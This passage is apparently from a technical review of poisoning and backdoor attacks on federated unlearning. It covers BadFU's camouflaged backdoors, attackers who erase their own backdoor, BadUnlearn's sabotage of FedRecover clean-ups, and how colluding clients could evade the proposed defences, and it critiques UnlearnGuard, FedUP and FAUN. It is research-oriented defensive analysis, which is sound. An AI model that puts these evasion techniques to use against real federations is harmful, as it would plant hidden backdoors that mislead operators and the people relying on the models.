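ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer image-recognition network. FedU and SIFU are two further unlearning methods. With FedU, the requesting client estimates the deleted data's influence on the model and subtracts it from its own update, while the other clients train a little to keep the model accurate. With SIFU, the server records how strongly each client could have affected the model in each round. It then goes back to a point where the requesting client's effect was still below a set limit, adds random noise to mask what is left and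 continues training from there.

Overall accuracy showed little sign of the attack. The CIFAR-10 model was 84.8% accurate before the deletion and 83.9% accurate after retraining, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without an attacker.

The increase in success rate varied with the network and the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, another image network, FedEraser raised the success rate from 11.3% to 49.2%, while retraining raised it to 91.0%. On MNIST with LeNet-5, a small older network, the rate after FedEraser was 68.6%. (The paper's text gives about 65% for VGG-16 and 50% for LeNet-5, which reverses the order in its table.) Blended, a less visible trigger that mixes a watermark-like pattern into the whole image, reached 70.3% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 after retraining and 53.7% after FedEraser.

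Another table, which compares FedAvg with two other training methods, FedSGD and FedProx, seems to have two sets of FedProx results swapped. For FedProx, it gives an accuracy of 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with the BadNet trigger and 83.9% on MNIST with Blended. The other accuracies are all around 85% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on MNIST, so the two sets probably belong in each other's place. Lu and colleagues conclude from these results that the Blended attack is noticeably weaker on MNIST under FedProx. With the results swapped back, the attack would reach 99.2% there after retraining, about the same as under the other two methods. The preprint's record lists a single version and no journal or conference, which may be why such errors remain.

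### Exact unlearning makes the attack stronger

The attack worked best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the server retrained from scratch. An unlearning algorithm that more closely matched retraining would therefore help the attacker.

The backdoor appears because unlearning aims to produce the model that training without the deleted data would have given. Without the camouflage samples, the attacker's data contains only clean samples and images with a patch and a false label. A model trained on that data has a backdoor, so a backdoored model is the correct result of the request. FedMUA gets part of its effect from removing more than the model learned, but BadFU doesn't need any unlearning error.

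BadFU's backdoor is only loosely "dormant" when the server retrains. Retraining discards the old model and whatever was hidden in it. The new model then learns the backdoor from scratch, because the attacker takes part again, this time with nothing to offset its backdoor samples. The second training run is therefore an ordinary poisoning attack by one client in five.

The deletion request lets the attacker activate the backdoor after the model has passed its tests at the end of the first training run and the partners have accepted it. If the partners regard unlearning as an administrative task and don't repeat those tests, they will examine the unlearned model less closely than the first. A server could remove this advantage by applying the same checks on updates and the same tests before release to every unlearned model, but it would still have to detect an ordinary backdoor, which is difficult.

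The deletion request is less useful to the attacker if the federation never stops training, because the client could get much the same result by leaving the camouflage samples out of its next update.

### How FedEraser could delete single samples

The FedEraser results need a closer look, because the version in the 2020 paper *Federated Unlearning* only removes whole clients, by rebuilding the model without the departing client. *FedCARE* (2026) also describes FedEraser as limited to client-level unlearning.

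Used in that way, FedEraser would defeat BadFU. It would remove the attacker's backdoor samples along with its camouflage samples, and the honest clients have no images with the patch. The success rate should then fall to about that of a model without a backdoor. Lu and colleagues measured 90.8%, so they must have used a version in which the attacker stays.

The paper doesn't explain what that version does. The main text describes the usual method, which leaves out the departing client. The appendix states that on receiving a request "each client retrains the local model" and sends its updates to the server. This most likely means that the attacker also retrains, on its data minus the camouflage samples, and that the server combines the attacker's fresh updates with its stored ones, as it does for the other clients. Since the fresh update sets the direction, the attacker could then steer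 the model towards the backdoor.

A similar question arises for SIFU, which was also designed to remove whole clients. If SIFU masks the attacker's entire contribution with noise, the attacker presumably restores the backdoor by taking part in the training rounds that follow. Lu and colleagues don't say whether it takes part in them.

The figures for FedEraser and SIFU are therefore best read as results for adapted versions of these methods. A server that ran FedEraser as published would not be open to this attack from a single client. The retraining figures don't have this problem, since removing particular samples and retraining is well defined.

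### Why robust aggregation and Neural Cleanse miss it

The server is unlikely to catch a BadFU client by screening updates for extreme values during training. Many backdoor attacks on federated learning enlarge the malicious client's update so that it dominates the average, which makes it stand out. A BadFU client instead uses ordinary training and sends an update of normal size, in which most of the backdoor's effect has already cancelled out.

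Lu and colleagues tested two robust aggregation rules, the median and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose after the deletion from 6.6% to 96.3% with the median and from 7.2% to 77.0% with the trimmed mean. On MNIST, it rose from 1.1% to 84.0% with the median and from 1.4% to 94.3% with the trimmed mean.

The rules made the backdoor harder for the server to notice before the deletion. On CIFAR-10, the rate at that stage was 21.6% under the plain average but 6.6% under the median, which suppressed the part of the backdoor that the camouflage had missed.

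The high rates after the deletion are harder to interpret. In the example with one number, the attacker sends 1.0 once the camouflage is gone, and the four honest clients send 0. The median of these five values is 0, so the backdoor should fail if the server also uses the median while unlearning. Lu and colleagues attribute the high rates to the defence acting during training and the backdoor appearing during unlearning. This suggests that the defence was switched off during unlearning, but they don't say so, and they don't name the unlearning method they tested.

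The other possibility is that the median doesn't stop even an ordinary backdoor in this set-up. With non-IID data, the honest clients' values are spread out, so an attacker can shift the median without being an outlier. Testing a plain backdoor attack against the median would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't do this. If the rule was off during unlearning, keeping it on might be an effective defence with little overhead.

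Neural Cleanse takes the finished model and, for each class, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to its target class, so the change needed for that class should be unusually small. The method converts the size of each change into an index and flags any class with an index below −2.

Lu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, with class 0 (aeroplane) as the target. For the BadFU model, class 0 had an index of −0.12, far from the threshold. But Neural Cleanse also missed an ordinary, unhidden backdoor (−0.71) and wrongly flagged a class in the model with no backdoor (−2.24). The index changed from one run to the next.

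So the test shows that Neural Cleanse doesn't work well on these federated models, but it gives almost no evidence of how well BadFU hides. Lu and colleagues suggest that federated models fit their training data less closely than centrally trained ones, which makes backdoor patterns fainter. Neural Cleanse's failure to detect the ordinary backdoor is the more worrying result for a server that planned to scan its model after each deletion, because the scan would then be looking for an ordinary backdoor.

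Newer detectors might do better. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) introduces SURA, a screening method based on how a model responds to unlearning. With only ten clean images on the server, it held the average success rate of six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-100 to 0.53%. Such a detector could suit BadFU because unlearning activates BadFU's hidden behaviour, but this is a guess until someone tests it on camouflaged samples.

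Cleaning the model after the backdoor has appeared may not be easy either. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a related attack and reports how it fared against fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data. The activated backdoor survived until the defence had removed a large number of neurons, and by then the model had lost much of its normal accuracy. The attack's doctored samples also have labels that look correct, so even someone able to inspect them would not find obvious mislabelling.

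### The backdoor leaks before the deletion

Lu and colleagues describe the backdoor as effectively concealed before the deletion. Its success rate then was between 11% and 24% in the main BadNet experiments, and about 40% on CIFAR-100 when there were as many camouflage samples as backdoor samples. These rates are low only compared with those after the deletion.

A model's ordinary error rate gives a rough estimate of how often it would choose a particular wrong class without a backdoor. The CIFAR-10 model was wrong about 15% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label fewer than 2% of other images "aeroplane". The observed rate was 21.6%, more than ten times as high. The same calculation for the two-layer MNIST model gives about 0.3%, compared with an observed 24.1%. The patch itself may confuse a clean model slightly, but probably not this much.

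Only the attacker knows the trigger, so a server would have to guess the patch to test for it. If it guessed correctly, it would see at once that something was wrong. The leak is useful mainly because a detector could pick it up, so a search before release might still find the backdoor. Someone who noticed odd ratings on one hospital's scans might also have a lead before any deletion took place.

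An attacker can make the backdoor less active before the deletion by using more camouflage samples. When Lu and colleagues raised the number of camouflage samples from half to twice the number of backdoor samples, the success rate before the deletion fell from about 40% to below 20% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After the deletion, it stayed above 90% on MNIST and around 80% on CIFAR-10 at every ratio. This makes sense because the server removes all the camouflage samples. On CIFAR-100, doubling the camouflage reduced the success rate before the deletion from 39.6% to 26.8%, while the rate after retraining barely changed, from 99.6% to 99.2%.

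Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that the backdoor is less well hidden on CIFAR-100, and they think the attack may struggle with larger and more complex data. They tested only image classification, not text or generative models. They also expect a federation of many phones to be harder to attack, since a malicious client would take part less often and the honest clients' updates would counteract its own.

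The leak doesn't always grow with the difficulty of the task, though. With the Dirichlet split, the BadNet rate on CIFAR-10 was only 5.7% before the deletion and 98.2% after retraining, so a server can't count on seeing a large leak. On MNIST, a much easier task, the Blended trigger already worked on 40.3% of images before the deletion.

A harmless client's deletion request did not activate the backdoor. After the request, the BadNet rate fell from 21.6% to 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.1% to 14.0% on MNIST. The request removes neither group of the attacker's samples, so the balance between them remains. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the model's accuracy from 84.8% to 81.3%, a bigger drop than the attacker's request caused, so a server that used accuracy to look for suspicious deletions would have suspected the harmless client.

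### Attackers who erase their own backdoor

An attacker can also use unlearning to remove a backdoor that already works. In *Get Rid Of Your Trail*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2023) let the attacker do this before the server finds the backdoor and looks for whoever put it there. The attacker makes no deletion request. When the server picks it for a round, it trains its local model to do worse at the backdoor task and sends the result as a normal update. Its loss also rewards accuracy on its clean data and penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for that accuracy, so that its update doesn't stand out. Alam and colleagues simulated 100 clients, one of them malicious, with IID image data. The attacker inserted the backdoor until it worked 90% of the time and began removing it five rounds later. By the end, the backdoor's success rate was on average between 42% and 49% lower, depending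 on the set-up, than if the attacker had stopped contributing and let the backdoor fade. The sizes of its updates overlapped with those of honest clients. In most of these tests, however, the attacker took part in every round of the removal, although the server normally picked ten of the 100 clients at random. Without that assumption, removal took considerably longer. Removal was also less effective when the server added random noise as a defence against backdoors. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) also considers attackers who revoke a backdoor through machine unlearning once it has served its purpose, and presents this as a way to avoid long-term detection and tracking.

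### Checking the request or removing the whole client

The checks that would hamper FedMUA don't help against BadFU, because a BadFU client deletes samples it did train on. Fingerprints collected before training would match these samples, confirming that they belonged to the client but not revealing their purpose.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the server compare the data marked for deletion with the distribution of benign training data and reject suspicious requests. If the server had access to the samples, this check would reveal hundreds of images with the same patch in the corner. But clients would have to send the server their data, which would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

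They also propose adding noise during unlearning, as in differential privacy, which limits how much any one sample can affect the result. They acknowledge that this would reduce accuracy. Their SIFU experiment gives some reason to doubt the defence, since SIFU already adds noise to the model and the attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time. Noise can hide traces of what the model learned earlier, but it does little to stop an attacker from teaching the model the same thing again afterwards.

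Ng and colleagues list robustFU, a defence against malicious deletion requests. It generates conflict samples and reweights clients' updates during unlearning. To help against BadFU, it would have to give the attacker's updates a low weight, which would require distinguishing them from the updates of an honest client with unusual data.

A blunter remedy is to remove every contribution of any client that makes a deletion request. Lu and colleagues did not test this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Deleting the attacker's whole contribution would remove the backdoor samples along with the camouflage, and FedEraser as published already removes clients entirely. If the client rejoined, it would have to install its backdoor through ordinary training, without the advantage of a model that the partners had already accepted.

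This remedy would harm honest clients. If a hospital had to delete one patient's record, the model would lose the hospital's whole contribution, including what it had learned from all the other patients there. With five clients and non-IID data, one client may hold most of the examples of some class, so each removal could seriously damage the model. Hospitals would also have a reason to delay or discourage erasure requests from their patients. The remedy might be tolerable where deletions are rare and clients hold similar data, but in few other cases.

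Two colluding clients could get around it by dividing the samples. In the one-number example, client A trains only on the backdoor samples and sends 1.0, while client B trains only on the camouflage samples and sends −0.8. With three honest clients, the average is again 0.04 and the backdoor stays hidden. B then asks to leave. The server removes B completely, as required, and the average over the four remaining clients becomes 1.0 / 4 = 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.1.

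Dividing the attack this way leaves the whole backdoor in A's update with nothing to mask it, so a server that inspects individual updates is more likely to notice it. The median of the five values is also 0 both before and after B leaves. The cancellation may be less exact in practice, because A and B each train for several passes before the server averages their models. Lu and colleagues consider only a single malicious client, so their work doesn't show how well a pair would do. If the server uses a plain average, though, removing the whole client that requests deletion is no longer enough, because A's backdoor remains and B's request gives the server no reason to suspect A.

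## Attackers who take part in the clean-up and keep the poison in (BadUnlearn)

FedMUA and BadFU both begin with a deletion request from the attacker. In a clean-up, the server starts the unlearning to remove the influence of malicious clients it has found. The server usually needs help from the remaining clients, and if some of those are malicious too, they can put the poison back. Wang, Ma and colleagues call this attack BadUnlearn in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) and propose a defence, UnlearnGuard. The attack mainly targets FedRecover, a method that uses fewer resources than retraining, which Cao, Jia and colleagues introduced in *FedRecover* (2022).

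### How FedRecover rebuilds the model

A server that discovers malicious clients late doesn't know when they started attacking, so it can't simply go back to an earlier model. FedRecover restarts from the initial model, as retraining does, but the server does most of the computation. It uses every global model and client update stored during the original training to estimate what each remaining client would send now.

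In FedRecover, an update is a gradient, which the server multiplies by a learning rate and subtracts from the model. A negative update therefore pushes the model up. The server estimates a client's update in a given round as follows:

estimated update = stored update + H × (rebuilt model − original model)

The stored update is the one the client sent in the same round of the original training. The bracket is the difference between the rebuilt model and the model the client received in that round. H is a Hessian, like the one in FedMUA's influence calculation, but for a single client's data, and it describes how the client's gradient changes as the model changes.

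The one-number example, with A and B at 1 and C at 10, shows how the correction works. Each client's loss is half the squared distance between the model and its value, and the learning rate is 0.5. In the original training, C's first update helped move the model to 2, where A's gradient was 2 − 1 = 1. Without C, the first round moves the rebuilt model only to 0.5. H is 1 for this loss, so the server estimates A's second update as 1 + 1 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.5, and B's is the same. Subtracting half of that from 0.5 gives 0.75, which matches retraining, whereas FedEraser ended at 1.

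The estimate is exact here because H is the same everywhere. In a neural network, H varies and has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to store. The server therefore approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that infers the curvature from recent changes. If A sent 1 when the model was at 2 and actually sends −0.5 when it is at 0.5, both its update and the model have fallen by 1.5, so the server infers a slope of 1.

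This inference needs some real updates from the clients. By default, the server asks for them in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. It also asks any client whose estimated update contains an unusually large value for a real update. Cao and colleagues used 2,000 rounds on MNIST, so the scheduled requests alone cover 222 rounds, or 11%. This is consistent with the saving of about 88% in client work that they measured.

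In FedRecover's experiments, with 40 of 100 clients malicious and the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule, a backdoor worked on every marked MNIST image. FedRecover and retraining both cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%. When the server replayed the stored updates without the correction, the rebuilt model performed close to random guessing.

Cao and colleagues also tested cases where the server failed to detect up to half of the malicious clients, which then attacked whenever it asked for a real update. The error stayed close to that of retraining, except under the plain average when 40% or more went undetected. They attribute the similar error to the small number of rounds in which the attackers can act.

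The test was fairly weak, however. Cao and colleagues' default set-up has 20 malicious clients, so at most ten would escape detection, or 11% of the 90 clients left. Those ten used an ordinary poisoning attack. For the backdoor attack, the escaped attackers could also enlarge their updates to make up for the attackers who had been removed, but the attack's success stayed low. Cao and colleagues left attacks designed for the whole sequence of training, detection and recovery to future work.

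A false update can also do damage in later rounds, because the server uses it to infer the slope. If A sends 2.5 instead of −0.5 in the example, the server infers a slope of (2.5 − 1) / (0.5 − 2) = −1. Its estimates of A's updates will then change in the wrong direction until it next asks A to send one.

### Pulling the rebuilt model back

BadUnlearn's attackers behave honestly during the original training, so the server has no reason to remove them. When the clean-up begins, they already have the poisoned global model, because the server sends the model to its clients. Their aim is to bring the rebuilt model as close to it as possible. Wang and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

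minimise ‖w# − Agg(g₁, …, gₙ)‖

Here w# is the poisoned model at the end of the original training, g₁ to gₙ are the clients' updates during the clean-up, and Agg is the server's aggregation rule. The double bars denote straight-line distance.

If the server takes a plain average, a single client can do this in one round. Suppose again that B is C's accomplice. The poisoned model was 3, the rebuilt model is at 0.5, and the server asks A and B for real updates. A sends its true update, −0.5. If B sends −9.5, the average is −5, and subtracting half of that raises the model by 2.5, back to 3. B has to know or guess A's update to hit 3 exactly, but a rough guess would get the model close.

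A median prevents such a jump, but the attackers keep some influence. If 16 of 80 clients send extremely low values for a parameter, the median falls at about the 38th percentile of the 64 honest values instead of the 50th. As with BadFU, this matters mainly when non-IID data spread out the honest clients' values. The attackers can shift every parameter this way in every round in which they send real updates.

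The optimisation problem is hard to solve directly because rules such as the median are not differentiable, so the attackers can't follow a gradient to the best update. Wang and colleagues simplify it by having every attacker send the same kind of update:

g = w# + ε × ψ, where ψ = −sign(w#)

ψ is −1 for each positive parameter of the poisoned model and +1 for each negative one. If w# is (0.3, −0.2) and ε is 0.1, the attackers send (0.2, −0.1). They only have to choose the single number ε, which they adjust by trial and error until the aggregate is as close to w# as they can get it.

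The formulas don't quite fit the training procedure in the same paper. They compare a model with an aggregated update, which the server then subtracts from its current model. If the aggregate were w#, a rebuilt model starting from 0 would move away from the poisoned model, to −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 in the example. The formulas would make sense if clients sent whole models for the server to average, because the aggregate would then be the new model. The conference poster by Wang and colleagues has the same formula, so I read it as a statement of the attackers' aim. Anyone trying to reproduce the attack would need to know how the code handles this.

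### The clean-up under attack on MNIST

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID shares of MNIST. Twenty clients attacked the original training, and the server then removed all of them. Of the remaining 80, 16 had behaved well until the clean-up, which they attacked. In total, 36 of the 100 clients were malicious, which is a lot for a federation of banks, though perhaps less so for one that anyone can join.

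In most tests, the first 20 attackers used the Trim attack, which crafts updates to push the aggregate away from where honest clients would take it. This attack raises the model's overall error instead of planting a backdoor. The table gives the share of test images each model got wrong.

| Model | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without any attack | 4% | 6% | 6% |
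| Poisoned by the Trim attack | 23% | 41% | 20% |
| Retrained from scratch, clean-up not attacked | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| FedRecover, clean-up not attacked | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| FedRecover, Trim attack on the clean-up | 6% | 15% | 16% |
| FedRecover, BadUnlearn | 24% | 39% | 23% |
| UnlearnGuard with distance filter, BadUnlearn | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| UnlearnGuard with direction filter, BadUnlearn | 6% | 9% | 6% |

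With BadUnlearn, FedRecover's error after the clean-up was about the same as before it. The Trim attack did far less damage during the clean-up, as Cao and colleagues had also found. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that BadUnlearn's attackers pull towards the same fixed target in every round, so their small shifts add up.

Two models can make the same number of mistakes on different images, so similar error rates don't prove that the attackers restored the poisoned model. Wang and colleagues don't report the distance between the rebuilt and poisoned models, which the attack is meant to minimise. Under the trimmed mean, the attack also added less error than it seems to, because FedRecover's error was already 15% without an attack on the clean-up.

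The backdoor results are clearest under the plain average, where the backdoor worked on 99% of marked images before the clean-up and 98% after it, while the error on ordinary images was 4%. An operator who tested only ordinary images would conclude that the clean-up had succeeded.

Under the median and the trimmed mean, the backdoor succeeded on just 1% of images in the poisoned model, so the attackers had no working backdoor to restore. Its success rates of only 2% and 3% after the clean-up therefore don't show that robust rules resist BadUnlearn. Cao and colleagues got a working backdoor past the trimmed mean with 40 malicious clients, so a similar set-up could test this.

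When nobody had attacked the original training, BadUnlearn did little harm, and FedRecover's error was 6% or 7% under all three rules. One would expect this, because BadUnlearn pulls the model back to its earlier state, which in this case was clean.

The attackers don't need much information. In the main tests, they knew every client's updates and the server's aggregation rule. When they knew only their own updates and designed their attack for the median rule, whichever rule the server used, FedRecover's error was 22%, 38% and 23%, almost the same as in the main tests. Keeping the rule secret would therefore not protect the server.

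BadUnlearn sometimes left the model worse than it was before the clean-up. With FLAME, an aggregation method that also filters out suspected attackers, the poisoned model's error was 6%, but it rose to 21% after FedRecover's clean-up under attack. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of attackers in the clean-up from 5% to 50%, FedRecover's error rose from 12% to 89%, which is about as bad as random guessing among ten digits and much worse than any of the poisoned models. Two other unlearning methods, FATS and TFUA, ended with errors of 25% and 22%.

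The paper has no result for retraining from scratch with the same 16 attackers taking part. They would send updates in all 2,000 rounds instead of a few hundred, so retraining might do worse than FedRecover. If so, the cause would be the undetected attackers rather than FedRecover's shortcuts, and a server couldn't avoid the problem by retraining in full.

### How UnlearnGuard decides when to ask a client

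UnlearnGuard keeps FedRecover's formula for estimating updates but changes when the server requests real ones. The server requests them from every remaining client in the first five rounds. After that, it relies on its estimates and requests a real update from a client only if the estimate for that client fails a check. UnlearnGuard drops FedRecover's requests in every tenth round and at the end.

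The distance version of the check compares the estimate with the updates that the same client sent in the corresponding round of the original training and the five rounds before it. The server accepts the estimate if

largest distance from the estimate to a stored update ≤ largest distance between any two stored updates

Suppose the six stored updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, so the largest distance between two of them is 0.5. An estimate of 1.2 passes because it is at most 0.3 from any of them. An estimate of 0.7 is 0.7 away from 1.4, so it fails and the server asks the client for its real update. For a model with one parameter, the check accepts anything within the range of the stored values.

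The distance check doesn't detect when an estimate points in the wrong direction, and Wang and colleagues note that attackers could exploit this with small updates. They therefore add a version that compares the directions of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The server also rescales each accepted estimate to the median length of the client's stored updates.

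Under BadUnlearn, UnlearnGuard's error was 7% to 14% with the distance check and 6% to 9% with the direction check, and the backdoor worked on at most 1% of images. With the distance check, the error was nearly the same whether or not anyone attacked the clean-up, but under the median and the trimmed mean it was still about twice as high as after retraining. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the filters, and the error barely changed, with a maximum of 16%. All of these results are for MNIST, the easiest of the standard image datasets.

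Both filters check the server's own estimates. When an estimate fails, the server asks the client for its real update and uses it without checking it, which gives a malicious client a chance to send a harmful one. UnlearnGuard's algorithm allows the server to rescale the update "if necessary", which would limit its length but not its direction.

An attacker might be able to cause this by sending very steady updates during the original training, which leaves a narrow range for the check to accept. The rebuilt model follows a different path from the poisoned one, so the estimates for this client should often fall outside that range, and the server would keep asking it for updates. The attackers in BadUnlearn already behave well during training, so they would give up little by doing this. The experiments with an informed attacker don't cover this case, because the training-phase attackers there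 use the Trim attack.

This makes it hard to tell why UnlearnGuard works. The filters may catch bad estimates, or the server may request fewer updates from the attackers than it would under FedRecover. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the server requested updates, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

UnlearnGuard needs as much storage as FedRecover, and the papers on both report a maximum of 200 GB. With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, that is about 1 MB per client per round, enough for a network with about 250,000 parameters. ResNet-18, which BadFU attacked, has about 11 million parameters and would need roughly 9 TB in the same federation. Cao and colleagues estimate 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small network. *FedUP* also warns that an intruder could use the stored updates to reconstruct clients' private data.

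### The direction check as printed

In the paper, the server accepts an estimate under the direction check if

largest cosine between the estimate and a stored update ≤ largest cosine between any two stored updates

The formula doesn't require the two stored updates on the right-hand side to be different. Any update has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the right-hand side is always 1. No cosine can exceed 1, so every estimate passes.

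Requiring two different updates would not fix the condition, because the inequality is also reversed. Suppose the two most similar stored updates have a cosine of 0.9. An estimate pointing in the opposite direction to the client's past updates would have negative cosines with them and pass, while an estimate identical to one of them would have a cosine of 1 and fail. Larger distances mean less agreement but larger cosines mean more, so the inequality has to be reversed when cosine replaces distance. A sensible version would accept an estimate if its smallest cosine with the stored updates is at least as large as the smallest cosine between any two of them.

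The same condition appears on the poster, so it is probably not a typo in one version of the paper. A brief search found no public code that would settle the question and no independent test of UnlearnGuard.

If the code follows the printed formula, the server never asks clients for real updates after the fifth round. This would explain why the direction version resisted the attack best, since the attackers could act in only five of 2,000 rounds. But Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover's error began to rise once the server requested real updates much less often than every tenth round, so an error of 4% to 9% after 1,995 rounds of estimation alone would be surprising unless the rescaling helps a great deal. The code may well use a different condition. Either way, the good results for the direction version are not evidence for the check described in the paper.

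### What UnlearnGuard's theorem covers

Wang and colleagues describe UnlearnGuard as provably robust against existing poisoning attacks and BadUnlearn. Their theorem limits how far the rebuilt model can be from a retrained one after t rounds:

distance after t rounds ≤ qᵗ × (distance at the start) + (1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q) × η × M, where q = √(1 − ημ)

η is the learning rate, and M is the largest error in any estimated update. μ measures the least amount by which every client's loss curves upwards. Since q is less than 1, the first term fades as training goes on, and it is zero if both models start from the same point. The second term levels off at about 2M/μ when the learning rate is small. So the more accurate the estimates are, the closer the rebuilt model stays to the retrained one.

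The theorem assumes that the server has detected all malicious clients. BadUnlearn requires that the server has missed some, so the theorem doesn't apply to the attack. The bound is also the same one that Cao and colleagues had already proved for FedRecover, which BadUnlearn defeats. It doesn't depend on the filters, so it can't show that UnlearnGuard is safer than FedRecover.

It also requires strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. So, like the influence formula in FedMUA, it doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, such as the MNIST model in the experiments. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for complex models and rely on experiments for those. Wang and colleagues call the assumptions mild.

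The case for UnlearnGuard therefore depends on one dataset and a filter whose published definition doesn't work. The distance version is better supported, but a server using it would still need clients to answer honestly whenever a check failed.

### Attackers who want the clean-up to happen

An attacker may also benefit from getting caught. In *FedUP*, clients that repeatedly trigger unlearning may want to make the model forget valuable knowledge as well as stop it from converging. Only the server can start a clean-up there, so instead of requesting deletion, these clients behave suspiciously enough for the server to detect them.

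In FedUP, the server waits for a minimum number of training rounds, for example ten, between clean-ups. If it detects more malicious clients in the meantime, it removes their influence together in the next clean-up. In the poisoning experiments, the model recovered within one to four rounds, so a ten-round wait would leave at least six undisturbed rounds out of every ten. However, a newly detected attacker's influence can stay in the model until the wait ends.

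The clean-up itself needs no archive, because the server works only with the models from the latest round:

1. The server averages the malicious clients' models and, separately, the benign clients' models.
2. For each weight (a parameter on one of the network's connections), it squares the difference between the two averages and multiplies it by the weight's value in the global model. The result is high for weights that matter to the model and on which the two groups disagree.
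3. It takes the highest-ranked few per cent in each layer and sets them to zero in the benign average. It does this only in convolutional and fully connected layers.
4. The remaining clients train the pruned model for a few ordinary rounds to restore its accuracy.

Pruning means setting weights to zero, normally to shrink a network by removing its least important connections. FedUP prunes important ones instead. It prunes about 10% of the weights when clients' data are similar (IID), but only about 5% when they are not (non-IID), because a disputed weight is then more likely to hold something useful from an honest client.

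In one of the hardest tests, nine of 20 clients planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 model trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Pruning and two recovery rounds lowered the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 3%, while retraining took 47 rounds. Overall accuracy fell from 73% to 71%.

None of the experiments tests an attacker who provokes the clean-up. In the closest test, the server mistakes an honest client for a malicious one and prunes its influence. With ten clients and non-IID data, overall accuracy fell by only one point, from 75% to 74%, but accuracy on the removed client's own data fell from 91% to 80%. The honest client wasn't trying to do damage, so the result is weak evidence about a client that is.

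A deliberate attacker might steer the pruning, because the server prunes the weights on which the malicious models differ most from the benign ones, and the attacker controls its last model. It could change the weights that the federation needs most for some class of images and then let the server detect it, so that the server zeroes those weights. The fixed pruning percentage limits the damage, and the remaining clients would relearn what they can from their own data. If few of them hold examples of that class, recovery might take much longer than the one to four rounds in the experiments.

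An undetected attacker is also a problem for FedUP, because the server counts it as benign, includes its model in the benign average, and lets it train in the recovery rounds. FedUP does not check the updates from these rounds, but it needs so few of them that an attacker has much less time than in FedRecover.

### When detection misses someone, or a client comes back

The more recent *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FAUN. The method still assumes that the server has detected and removed every client that attacked, and also that it has collected a small clean dataset, which a federated server often lacks.

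The server averages each removed client's last ten updates to estimate which way that client was pushing the model. It uses the clean data to find a small change that makes this direction as harmful as possible, then subtracts the changed direction from the model. The remaining clients train throughout, and after about ten rounds the subtraction stops and they finish the repair. As printed, the formula for the subtraction would repeat the attackers' steps, because the paper also defines ordinary training as subtracting the clients' updates. Either the sign is wrong or the stored updates are changes to the model and not gradients.

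On MNIST, with six of 20 clients removed after a Trim attack, FAUN raised accuracy from 70.4% to 96.3%, compared with 97.8% after retraining. FAUN took 124 seconds, retraining took 406 and FedRecover took 790, so reducing client work, as FedRecover does, doesn't always make the clean-up faster.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test FAUN against an attacker who keeps taking part during unlearning. Such a client would send an update in each of FAUN's 50 rounds, and the server would average it in as if it were benign. BadUnlearn might also work against FAUN with the plain average they use by default, but nobody has reported trying it.

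None of the papers on FedRecover, BadUnlearn, FedUP and FAUN tests what happens when a removed client returns, for instance under a new name. Cao and colleagues do consider fake clients that an attacker injects into the federation, and mention looking for them through IP addresses, network behaviour and social graphs. A server that cannot reliably recognise a removed client has little to stop it from signing up again.

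The stored history in FedRecover and UnlearnGuard gives some protection during the clean-up. A client that has just joined has no stored updates for the server to correct. The server could ask it for a real update in every round, but this would give a returning attacker more influence than any other client. Limiting the clean-up to clients with a record from the original training is safer. This keeps out a removed client that rejoins under a new name, but not a client that did not attack during training, as in BadUnlearn.

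FedUP and FAUN have no such barrier, because their recovery rounds are ordinary training and a newcomer could join them at once. Even with FedRecover, the returning client could poison the model again once normal training resumed. It could also let the server catch it repeatedly to force more clean-ups, and only FedUP's waiting time would limit how often. Identity checks are easier for a group of hospitals, which knows its members and can exclude one by contract, than for the operator of an app on millions of phones, who may not be able to tell a new user from one already removed.

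## Clients who reconstruct what another client deleted

Unlike BadUnlearn's attackers, who had to interfere with the unlearning process, a curious client can follow every instruction and compare the global models from before and after a removal. Much of the difference between the models comes from the deleted data, so the deletion helps other participants recover it.

Suppose the server publishes the average of three clients' records, which is 3. One client deletes its record, and the server recalculates correctly and publishes 0. Anyone who knows that there were three records can work out the deleted one as 3 × 3 − 2 × 0 = 9, with no error, because the server unlearned it exactly.

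Ordinary training reveals less than unlearning because each round mixes the contributions of all participating clients. With a neural network, an observer has to estimate what was deleted instead of calculating it, but the models from before and after unlearning still reveal more together than either does alone. People who never asked for a deletion are also affected. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026) queried both models to infer which records remained in the training data.

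### A client that resents the withdrawal

Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, consider a remaining client that wants to punish the one that left. A withdrawal interrupts training, takes up the remaining clients' computing time and may leave them with a worse model, as one benign deletion request did in the BadFU experiments. A client without a grudge might also carry out the first part of the attack, such as a bank that wanted to know about a rival's customers.

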